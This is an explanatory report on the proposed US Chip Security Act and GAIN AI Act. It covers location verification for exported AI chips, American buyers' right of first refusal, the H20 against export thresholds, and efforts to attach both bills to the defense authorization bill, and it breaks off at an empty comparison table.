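# The Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act: location checks and domestic priority for American AI chips

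## How the United States controls AI chip exports, and why the defense bill matters

In 2025, members of Congress proposed two laws on the export of advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI systems. The Chip Security Act concerns where chips end up after they leave the country, and the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) concerns who gets the chance to buy them first. Neither had become law by early December 2026. Their sponsors have mainly tried to pass them as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, and the Chip Security Act was close to being included in the 2027 version.

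### Export licenses and the office that grants them

An export license is permission from the Commerce Department to send a controlled product to certain countries or buyers. AI chips fall under the rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). An earlier statute lapsed for the last time in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep export controls going for the next 17 years, until the passage of ECRA, which has no expiration date (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*).

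BIS keeps a numbered list of controlled items, where advanced AI chips are number 3A090. The controls apply to the first shipment abroad, later shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. A chip can therefore leave the United States lawfully and still reach a place or user its export terms do not allow. This is usually called diversion, and it includes smuggling.

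Once BIS registers an application, the Commerce Department has nine days to decide it, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go through three interagency bodies, the highest of which is a board of cabinet secretaries, and can then go to the president. The interagency stage must end within 90 days of registration, but the president has no deadline. Violators face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each criminal violation. The civil fine is $300,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

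The law gives the executive branch broad discretion over export controls. BIS can issue new controls as final rules without asking for public comment. Even where its policy is a "presumption of denial", it may approve sales case by case. Both bills would replace part of that discretion with legal requirements.

The debate over the bills also revives two older ideas in export control law. The first is protecting the domestic economy, which Congress listed as a reason for controls, alongside foreign policy and national security, in its first comprehensive peacetime export law in 1949. The regulations still allow controls for "short supply", and GAIN's preference for American buyers is close to that original purpose. The second is foreign availability, or whether a buyer could get a comparable product elsewhere. Congress has told the government to consider this since 1969, because if the buyer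 can, American firms lose sales and the control achieves little.

### How the rules measure a chip

Whether a chip needs a license depends mostly on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) is the export rules' measure of computing power. The formula, as printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

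TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for an operation that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Neural networks consist largely of such operations. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers conventionally count each one as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS may be the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. The exporter adds up the result over all processing units on the chip and, if the chip supports several bit lengths, uses the one that gives the highest total. A chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

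The other number is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. Only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count toward the area. BIS sorts chips into two groups, one controlled more strictly than the other, and a chip belongs to a group if it meets either of that group's two tests.

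| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Stricter (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Looser (3A090.b) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Looser (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

How the rules treat a data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 depends on the size of its die. On a die of 300 square millimeters, its density is about 6.7, which puts it in the stricter group. At 400 square millimeters the density is 5, which puts it in the looser group, and at 800 it is 2.5, which puts it outside both. A designer who wants to avoid the controls therefore has to accept a fairly slow chip on a large die. The rules also exempt chips under 4,800 TPP that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

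Neither number measures memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory. This omission matters for the first chip below.

### The H20, the H200 and Blackwell

The rules took this shape as BIS and Nvidia, the largest maker of advanced AI chips, responded to each other. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes these changes. In October 2022, BIS restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips (400 gigabytes per second instead of 600). In October 2023, BIS extended the restrictions to those chips, partly by introducing TPP and performance density, and Nvidia announced the H20 the next month.

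Three names come up throughout the debate:

- The H20 is a cut-down H100 for the Chinese market, with fewer cores but fast memory, which suits it to running finished AI models.
- The H200 is a more advanced chip than the H20, of the kind Nvidia sells to American customers.
- Blackwell is the generation after the H200.

As of early December 2026, the US government still allowed H200 sales to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

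### The AI Diffusion Rule and the H20 reversal

On January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the three tiers into which the rule sorted countries. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries faced caps on chip imports but could get more if data-center operators met security and reporting standards or if the country reached an agreement with Washington. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could not buy advanced chips. The rule also controlled exports of the weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) of the most advanced closed AI models.

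Companies were to comply with the Diffusion Rule from May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it was rescinding it. The law firm O'Melveny pointed out that the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force, including the license requirement for places like the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Critics still use the Diffusion Rule's name pejoratively. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, accuses GAIN's sponsors of reviving the rule's key features.

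In April 2025 the administration began to require a license for H20 sales to China, which was in effect a ban. It reversed course that summer, and in August BIS approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Chip Security Act was introduced in May. GAIN followed the reversal and was an attempt to deal with it, according to *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, from the AI news outlet Transformer.

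### Why sponsors want the defense bill

Most bills never become law. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 was only the 60th public law (Public Law 119-60) of the Congress that opened in January 2025. By June 2026, the same Congress had reached H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). More laws passed after that NDAA and before June 2026, but any one bill is still unlikely to pass.

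The defense bill is an exception, because Congress has passed one for every fiscal year for more than six decades. Members often use it to pass legislation that has little to do with the armed forces for that reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the bill. Congress enacted ECRA this way in 2018, as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019.

The defense bill's size also helps provisions attached to it become law. The version for fiscal year 2025 ran to 794 pages and authorized $883.7 billion. A president who objects to a few pages on chips has to accept them or veto the whole bill. Since the late 1970s, presidents have vetoed the defense bill for six fiscal years, and a defense act still became law for each of those years. But a contested provision may not reach the president, because negotiators need a text that can pass both chambers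 and may remove whatever threatens the rest of the bill.

### From committee text to signature

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process describes how the bill usually becomes law. The bills for fiscal years 2025 and 2027 show how much the actual process can differ.

1. The House and Senate Armed Services committees each write a bill, starting from the president's budget request. They debate and amend it in meetings called markups, which the Senate committee mostly holds behind closed doors. In June 2026 the House committee approved its text for fiscal year 2027 by 44 votes to 12, and the Senate committee approved its own by 18 to 9.
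2. Members then propose changes for the floor. The House first votes on a rule that fixes which amendments it will consider (312 of them in the rule proposed in June 2026), and it often adopts many in a single vote. A bill's floor managers can also gather agreed changes into one package, a manager's amendment. A provision in such a package can enter the bill without a separate vote of its own.
3. Each chamber passes its version, at least in theory. The House voted down its first rule for the 2027 bill, 198 to 224, and passed the bill itself on July 22, 2026, as Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reported. The Senate was slower. When Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the two versions in October, the Senate's was still the committee text.
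4. Negotiators, mainly from the two Armed Services committees, settle on one text. Traditionally they do so in a formal conference committee. In December 2024 the committees instead released their agreement as an amendment to an unrelated bill. A provision that only one chamber had adopted may survive this stage or vanish, and the explanatory statement published with a conference agreement lists the ones left out.
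5. Both chambers vote on the identical text. Members cannot amend a conference report, so each of them has to take or leave the whole. In the Senate, ending debate may require 60 votes. For fiscal year 2025 the House agreed by 281 to 140 on December 11, 2024, and the Senate by 85 to 14 a week later.
6. The president signs or vetoes the bill. President Biden signed that one on December 23. Since fiscal year 1977 the defense act has become law on average 45 days after the fiscal year begins on October 1.

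The fourth step is the riskiest for a chip provision because it comes late and happens largely out of public view. If the provision is dropped then, no member can restore it by amending the conference report.

### Why two other committees have a say

The Armed Services committees write the NDAA, but they do not oversee export controls. In the Senate, the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs does, and it has held a hearing on the subject, *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*. This arrangement goes back at least to 1949, when the Senate's Committee on Banking and Currency reported the first peacetime export control law. In the early postwar years, the controls served mainly to keep foreign demand from driving up American prices. In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee now oversees export controls, and it approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026.

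In the House, these committees' influence rests partly on procedure. A member who wants to offer an amendment on another committee's subject during the Armed Services markup typically needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to have the bill referred there. Without the waiver, the whole defense bill could have to go through a second committee. Later, either chamber may also appoint members of other committees to negotiate the parts of the bill that concern those committees.

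In the Senate, a committee chair's consent can matter just as much, because a chair whose approval is needed can hold up a provision by staying silent. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled support for adding a group of chip export bills to the defense package, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed from Politico. Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed.

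The Chip Security Act would require exported advanced AI chips to have a chip security mechanism, a technical or physical safeguard that can be used to check whether someone has diverted them. The GAIN AI Act would require chipmakers to give American buyers a right of first refusal, the chance to buy advanced chips on the offered terms before a buyer in China or another country of concern can.

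## What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on May 8, 2025, without cosponsors. The bill, S. 1705, went to the Senate Banking Committee. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version, H.R. 3447, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead.

The House bill's first sponsors were four Republicans (Huizenga, John Moolenaar, Rick Crawford and Darin LaHood) and four Democrats (Foster, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer), according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill. Moolenaar chairs the House Select Committee on China. By March 2026 the legislative tracker BillTrack50 listed more sponsors from both parties, including Republicans Elise Stefanik and Jay Obernolte and Democrats Brad Sherman and Jill Tokuda.

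The Senate and House bills impose the same duties on exporters and differ mainly in who studies further safeguards. Cotton's text, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), has the Commerce Department and the secretary of defense conduct the study together. Huizenga's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, assigns it to Commerce alone.

### The 2025 text

The bill covers chips that BIS lists under 3A090, computers listed under 4A090, some related entries, and anything that BIS later lists under a successor or similar number. This includes both the stricter and the looser group of chips, including gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The bill sets no performance threshold of its own, so BIS could widen or narrow the act's reach by changing its list.

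The Chip Security Act's main requirement is location verification. Within 180 days of enactment, the secretary of commerce would have to require that covered products be "outfitted with" chip security mechanisms that verify their location. Products would need the mechanism before anyone exports them, ships them on to another country or transfers them within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would not need it until someone moves or transfers them.

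A chip security mechanism can be software, firmware (low-level code that runs on the chip), hardware or a physical mechanism. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the text names no tracking method. Commerce may only demand techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so it could not make companies wait for better ones or invent them.

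Whether 180 days is enough depends on what Commerce requires. Critics in Transformer said major changes to a chip's architecture would take two to three years. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that a systematic rollout of location tracking could take as little as six months, assuming existing chips need only a firmware update. The bill permits software and firmware, so the longer estimate applies only if Commerce requires new hardware.

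Also within 180 days, Commerce must set up a reporting duty. Anyone with a license or other authorization to export a covered product would have to report "promptly" to the head of BIS on obtaining credible information that:

- the product is somewhere other than the location given in the application;
- someone has diverted it to a different user; or
- someone has tampered with it or tried to, for example by faking its location.

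The text does not define "promptly" or "credible". A company that can ship without a license or other authorization also appears to have no duty to report.

The act would also allow, but not require, Commerce to verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and make license holders supply the information for that record.

The rest of the bill deals with safeguards beyond location checks. Within a year of enactment, Commerce must study possible safeguards, including ways to prevent tampering, verify what kind of work a chip is doing, and change how a chip functions if someone has acquired it illegally. For each method, Commerce must weigh the cost, the effect on performance and the risk of creating new security holes, and estimate what it would cost an adversary to defeat the method at scale. If the secretary finds any of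 these mechanisms appropriate, Commerce must require them within two years of finishing the study. Cotton's office explained in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025) that this slower schedule allows for the years it takes to develop a new generation of chips.

Starting no later than two years after enactment, Commerce must also review newly developed mechanisms, and it must repeat the review annually for three more years. Each report to Congress must include any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips that carry approved mechanisms. The incentive for industry is that the government may let companies sell more chips to more countries if it can see where the chips are.

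### The March 2026 substitute

On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute that replaced the bill's entire text. The official record gives the vote as 42 to 0, although Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

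| | 2025 text | March 2026 substitute |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Enable reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Deadline for Commerce to require it | 180 days | One year |
| Accepted methods | Software, firmware, hardware or physical; no examples | The same, with examples that include periodic on-site audits |
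| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information about a wrong location, wrong user or tampering | The mechanism's failure to confirm that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| If the study finds suitable ones | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Record of locations and users | Optional | Optional |

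Much of this had been drafted by the summer of 2025. A marked-up version dated July 15, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), already replaced the 180-day deadline with one year and listed audits, company certifications and pings (signals exchanged with a chip to check its location) as acceptable mechanisms. That same month, according to Transformer, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association urged the committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements. Huizenga later credited "technical assistance" from the administration and feedback from industry, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Companies probably influenced the longer deadline, though Huizenga did not say which changes came from industry and which from the administration.

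The July draft still required location verification, but the March substitute has a narrower requirement. Under the 2025 text, a mechanism has to show where a chip is, while under the substitute it only has to show that the chip has not gone to certain places. Moving a chip from Malaysia to Indonesia without permission would trigger a report under the 2025 text, as would passing it to an undeclared user within Malaysia. Neither would necessarily trigger a report under the substitute, though both might still violate an export license.

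In another respect the substitute is stricter. The 2025 text requires a company to report when it has evidence of a problem. The substitute requires a report even without such evidence, if the mechanism still can't confirm that all is well after a reasonable time to check or repair it. A smuggler could therefore trigger a report by keeping a chip offline.

The substitute's new wording, which requires that exported chips be "secured by" a mechanism, also allows checks that don't change the chip. An auditor, for example, can count chips only after they arrive, which fits badly with a requirement to outfit them before export.

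Huizenga revised the text again in June 2026 and offered it as an amendment to the House defense bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives a full definition with four kinds of mechanism:

- Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved location.
- Periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for. These can come from a company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. The American company or its subsidiaries must certify that they keep continuous control over the chips, including their repair and disposal.
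- Ping-based location verification, using a trusted server at a known place.
- Any other mechanism or combination that Commerce decides can show, with "significant confidence", that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

The June text defines a destination of concern as any country under a US arms embargo, including China, plus any others that Commerce adds. It also drops from coverage gaming cards and other products not designed or marketed for data centers, along with ordinary central processors and network switches.

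Pings are the toughest of the named options, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarized in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), but they need a network connection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, defends audits as a way to accommodate data centers that operate offline.

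### What the bill leaves to Commerce

How much the act would change depends mostly on the rule Commerce writes. The department could meet the March requirement by requiring every covered chip to answer pings, or it could accept an occasional inventory. "Periodic" sets no minimum frequency, and the definition does not specify who must carry out the audits. "To the maximum extent practicable" sounds demanding, but it lets Commerce decide what is practicable.

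The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the March version would give BIS enough extra work for the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would finish the regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write the required reports. Ten people could hardly also inspect data centers around the world, so companies or outside firms would probably do most of the audits. The $12 million covers only the government's costs. The office did not estimate what chipmakers would spend on the mechanisms because it does not treat new conditions on an export license as a mandate on business.

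According to the same estimate, the March version partly closes the gap for unlicensed sales. Companies that produce, sell or transfer covered chips would have to give Commerce information on request, even if they need no license.

The June revision gives the department more room in several ways:

- It drops "to the maximum extent practicable". The requirement instead applies to the extent that it is consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself must send to Congress within 210 days. Those have to be technically feasible and cost-effective.
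- Commerce may set different mechanisms for different regions and companies, depending on the risk of diversion.
- The final rule "may include" a duty to report chips that a mechanism cannot account for. In March it had to.
- Commerce may waive any requirement, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments. It must find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security interests, and that its other export control powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It must give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

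The waiver would be hard to use because Commerce would have to make all three findings. Making the reporting duty optional is a bigger concession, because without that duty a company could learn that its chips have stopped responding to location checks and have no obligation under the rule to tell anyone. Breaking a rule that Commerce issues would violate the Export Control Reform Act and be punishable by that law's fines and prison terms.

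Commerce's freedom also affects a dispute about kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The 2025 text orders a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, which could include kill switches. The June revision drops that item and adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip work only in certain places). The July 2025 draft had a similar clause. Such clauses do not forbid Commerce from requiring kill switches; they only say that the act does not order it to. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund nevertheless presents this language as an explicit ban.

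Congressman Foster wants a later law to go further. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 about plans for a bill that would require a license to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect.

### Scheduled audits and long deadlines

Some critics want the act to be tougher. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. A site that knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating objects out first, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits.

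With smuggled chips, the buyer would more often need to hide that chips were missing, because auditors would be counting chips that ought to be present. Advance notice would help here too, since a buyer who had resold some chips could borrow servers for the day or fill the racks with empty cases. It would help much less if auditors checked the identity of each chip instead of counting boxes. The March definition allows Commerce to require identity checks and surprise visits but does not oblige it to.

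Rehman's other main complaint is that the March text gives Commerce too much time. If the president signed it at the end of December 2026, Commerce could wait until the end of December 2027 to require a basic mechanism. The 2025 text would have forced it to act by late June 2027. For more advanced mechanisms, the study could take until the end of 2028 and the requirement until the end of 2030, a year later than under the 2025 text. Commerce could also decide against requiring them. These are upper limits, as Rehman acknowledges, and Commerce could act sooner. But a department that disliked the policy could use all four years, and AI companies can release several generations of models in that time.

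Rehman would also make the record of chip locations and users mandatory, both for current enforcement and because it could help verify a future AI treaty. The record has been optional since the bill's first version, so the committee did not weaken this provision.

### An example: 1,000 chips to Malaysia

Suppose a server maker sells servers containing 1,000 covered chips to a data-center operator in Malaysia. Some months later, 200 of the chips go missing.

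Under the 2025 text, each chip would need a working way to verify its location before export. The server maker would probably rely on the chip's designer to provide this, for instance through firmware that answers pings. If the sale needs a license, the application would also list where the chips are going and who will use them.

The server maker has no set schedule for checking the chips after shipment. BIS may itself investigate where the chips are, add them to a record and ask the company for details.

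Then 200 chips stop responding to location checks. The company must report them once it has credible information that they are in the wrong place, have the wrong user or have been tampered with. The lack of response might not be enough, since the operator could have switched the machines off. If a ping places the chips in Indonesia, the company clearly has to report it. But if the sale needed no license or other authorization, the reporting duty seems not to apply.

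Under the March substitute, the server maker first has to find out which mechanism Commerce requires. If Commerce requires pings, the server maker prepares the chips much as it would under the 2025 text. If Commerce accepts audits, the server maker can ship ordinary servers and arrange for someone to count them in Malaysia. If an American cloud company runs the data center, the cloud company's attestations might be enough.

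The choice of mechanism determines how soon anyone notices that the chips are missing. With regular pings, it could take days. If auditors come every January and the chips disappear in February, it could take 11 months. Once the mechanism cannot confirm that the 200 chips have stayed out of China and other destinations of concern, BIS must receive a report after a reasonable period to check or repair the mechanism. The new rule requires this report even without evidence of where the chips went. If pings show that the chips are in Indonesia, however, the mechanism has confirmed that they are outside those destinations, and the rule would not necessarily require a report.

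The June revision would work much like the March text until the chips go missing. The server maker would then have to report them only if Commerce had included a reporting duty in its rule. None of the three versions would require the company to recover the chips or require a mechanism to disable them.

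## What the GAIN AI Act would require

The GAIN AI Act would apply earlier, when a chipmaker decides whom to sell to. A company that wanted to sell advanced AI chips to a Chinese buyer would have to certify that it had given American customers the right of first refusal and that the sale would not leave them waiting. Without that certification, BIS would have to refuse the export license.

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed the first version on September 2, 2025, as amendment SA 3714 to the Senate's defense bill. Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a stand-alone House bill, H.R. 5885, on October 31. Banks and Warren introduced a stand-alone Senate bill, S. 3150, on November 6, with Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and Democrats Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons. The stand-alone bills keep the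 certificate but cover fewer countries and chips, and they exempt some American companies from existing license requirements.

### Licenses and certificates in SA 3714

The *GAIN AI Act of 2025* amendment (Congressional Record, 2025) would require a license to export advanced chips, or products containing them, to most of the world. It exempts only countries in BIS country groups A:4, A:5 and A:6, which are mostly allies and partners.

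The certificate applies to a smaller set of destinations: countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China, and "countries of concern". In this version, countries of concern are those that the director of national intelligence believes host, or intend to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed country. Djibouti, where China has a naval base, would probably qualify. The amendment does not explain how a seller would find out which countries the director believes qualify.

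To apply for a license to one of these destinations, a seller would have to certify that it had taken or could meet each of these steps:

1. After deciding to make the sale, it gave notice of the deal where American buyers could see it, including the price and quantity.
2. It gave American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms.
3. It gave preference to the American buyers who asked.
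4. It has no current backlog of American requests for the same chip or a comparable one.
5. It cannot foresee that the export will create such a backlog, or reduce the production capacity available to make the chip for American buyers.
6. It is not offering foreign customers better prices or terms than it offers Americans.

Steps 1 to 3 make up the right of first refusal. They do not oblige the company to sell to anyone, since it could drop the Chinese deal and keep the chips. The rule on prices covers foreign customers in general, so a discount that the seller gave only to a German cloud company could block a sale to China.

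The seller must complete the three-week notice period before applying, so that time is in addition to the interagency review, which can take 90 days.

BIS would have to deny any application that lacks the certificate, and it could still refuse a certified sale on national security grounds. *BIS's New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips* (Yang and Shah, 2026) explains that BIS loosened its rules in January 2026, replacing its presumption of denial for certain AI chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. Under GAIN, BIS could still review sales this way, but only for sellers able to sign the certificate.

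BIS would have 90 days from enactment to write rules implementing these requirements. The rules would have to create an online portal where sellers post planned deals and American buyers submit requests. The portal would have to let BIS combine small requests, so that several startups could together buy a shipment that none of them could afford alone. The rules would also have to set penalties for misrepresentation and methods for deciding whether a sale creates a backlog or reduces American capacity.

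### The statement on the most powerful chips

SA 3714 also contains a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force. The statement recommends that the United States deny export licenses for the most powerful AI chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also recommends restricting sales of less advanced chips to countries of concern while American buyers are waiting for the same chips.

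The binding part of the amendment has no such ban, so a seller with a valid certificate could apply to send H200s to China, and BIS could approve the license. The H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by McGuire. That puts its TPP above 14,000, roughly three times the level at which the statement recommends denial. H.R. 5885 and S. 3150 omit the statement.

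### Testing the H20 against the thresholds

Under SA 3714, a chip counts as advanced if it meets any one of these tests:

- A TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6.
- A TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2.
- Memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second (GB/s), interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB/s, or a total of at least 1,700 GB/s for the two together.

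Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The first two tests use the same lower limits as the looser group in BIS's existing rules. The bandwidth test, which differs from those rules, is the one that covers the H20.

Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* (2023) lists the H20's speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives the chip a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a technical paper on measuring computing capacity, gives the same speed and bandwidth figures as the article.

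| Test | Threshold | H20 | Does the H20 meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | TPP of 2,400 and density of 1.6 | 2,368 and 2.9 | No, its TPP is 32 too low |
| Second | TPP of 1,600 and density of 3.2 | 2,368 and 2.9 | No, its density is too low |
| Third, memory | 1,400 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Third, interconnect | 1,100 GB/s | 900 GB/s | No |
| Third, total | 1,700 GB/s | 4,900 GB/s | Yes |

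The H20 misses the first test by just over 1%. It misses the second because its die is so large. The same TPP on a die of 740 square millimeters or less would give a density of at least 3.2, which meets the test. Nvidia chose these numbers carefully. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) describes the company as "perfectly straddling the line". But the H20's memory bandwidth is almost three times the limit in the bandwidth test.

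Memory bandwidth matters because a chip running a finished AI model spends much of its time fetching data from memory, and faster arithmetic does little good if the data arrives too slowly. McGuire writes that bandwidth is often more important than TPP for this kind of work. The H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at running models but far worse at training them, according to *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The paper recommended that BIS add memory bandwidth to its control parameters.

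The numbers in the bandwidth test also predate the bill. In April 2025, Intel told Chinese customers that it would need a license to sell them chips that reached 1,400, 1,100 or a combined 1,700 GB/s, according to *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, a Reuters story in The Sun Malaysia. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reported that the government had notified Nvidia on April 9 that it, too, faced a license requirement. GAIN would write these limits into law, so the administration could no longer drop them on its own.

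The amendment would not cover every chip that Nvidia designed for China. The L20, which Nvidia developed alongside the H20, has a TPP of 1,912, a density of 3.13 and memory bandwidth of 864 GB/s. It falls just short of the second test and well short of the third. AMD's MI308X has 5,300 GB/s of memory bandwidth, so the amendment would cover it whatever its processing power.

Fixed limits like these will cover more chips as technology improves. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) reports that memory bandwidth in Nvidia's best data-center chips grew by about 30% a year between 2007 and 2025, which is fast enough to double in less than three years. H.R. 5885 would let BIS add new technical parameters after 24 months, and S. 3150 after 36 months. But neither bill expressly lets BIS raise or remove the limits already in the text, so a chip that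 has become ordinary might stay covered until Congress acted.

### An example: 10,000 chips for a Chinese buyer

Suppose a seller plans to ship 10,000 H20s to a company in China at $12,000 each, roughly the average price IFP used in its estimates. Under SA 3714, the seller posts the price and quantity. Within 15 business days, one American firm asks for 4,000 chips and another for 2,000, both at $12,000.

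To go ahead with the Chinese deal, the seller must first sell those 6,000 chips to the American firms. It can then apply for a license to send the other 4,000 to China, but it must also certify that it meets the remaining conditions, and BIS must approve the license.

If a third American company ordered 500 comparable chips months ago and is still waiting, the seller has a backlog and cannot truthfully sign the certificate. BIS would then have to deny the license for all 4,000 chips, even if no American had responded to the notice.

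| What American buyers do | The most that may go to China |
|---|---|
| Nobody asks for the chips, and nobody is waiting for others | 10,000 |
| They ask for 6,000, and nobody is waiting for others | 4,000 |
| They ask for 10,000 or more | 0 |
| They ask for 6,000, and one firm is waiting for 500 comparable chips | 0 |
| Nobody asks for the chips, but one firm is waiting for 500 comparable chips | 0 |

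The right of first refusal removes only as many chips from the Chinese order as Americans want to buy, whereas the backlog clause can stop the whole order because of a single unfilled request. The backlog clause would probably matter more for the H20, because an American company that can buy an H200 or a Blackwell chip has little reason to want an H20. A notice offering H20s might attract no requests, even while the same companies waited for better chips.

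Much therefore depends on what counts as "comparable". Transformer reported that Nvidia regards the H20 as categorically distinct from the more advanced chips it sells to Americans. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told Transformer that the distinction makes little sense, since the chips share components and come from the same factories. A queue for Blackwell chips would not count as a backlog for H20s if BIS agreed with Nvidia, but if it agreed with McGrail, a long enough queue could stop sales of almost any Nvidia data-center chip to China.

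The clause on future supply has a similar problem. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H20 and H200, compete with Blackwell for much of the same memory, logic manufacturing and advanced packaging, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). But SA 3714 covers only the capacity to make "the circuit or product" in question for Americans. A seller could argue that H20 production does not reduce the American supply of H20s, even if it reduces Blackwell production.

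SA 3714 also does not define "backlog". Read literally, the term could include the 6,000 chips that the American firms have just requested, at least until the seller delivers them. The right of first refusal would then become a temporary ban whenever anyone used it. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since the amendment provides for buyers who want only part of an order.

### What the later bills changed

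The Senate passed its defense bill with a GAIN provision on October 9. Two weeks later, Banks said of a rewritten text, "we've made it stronger in a lot of ways" (Bloomberg Government, *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill*, 2025). The stand-alone bills are stricter in places, but overall they would be easier for sellers to comply with.

| | SA 3714 | H.R. 5885 | S. 3150 |
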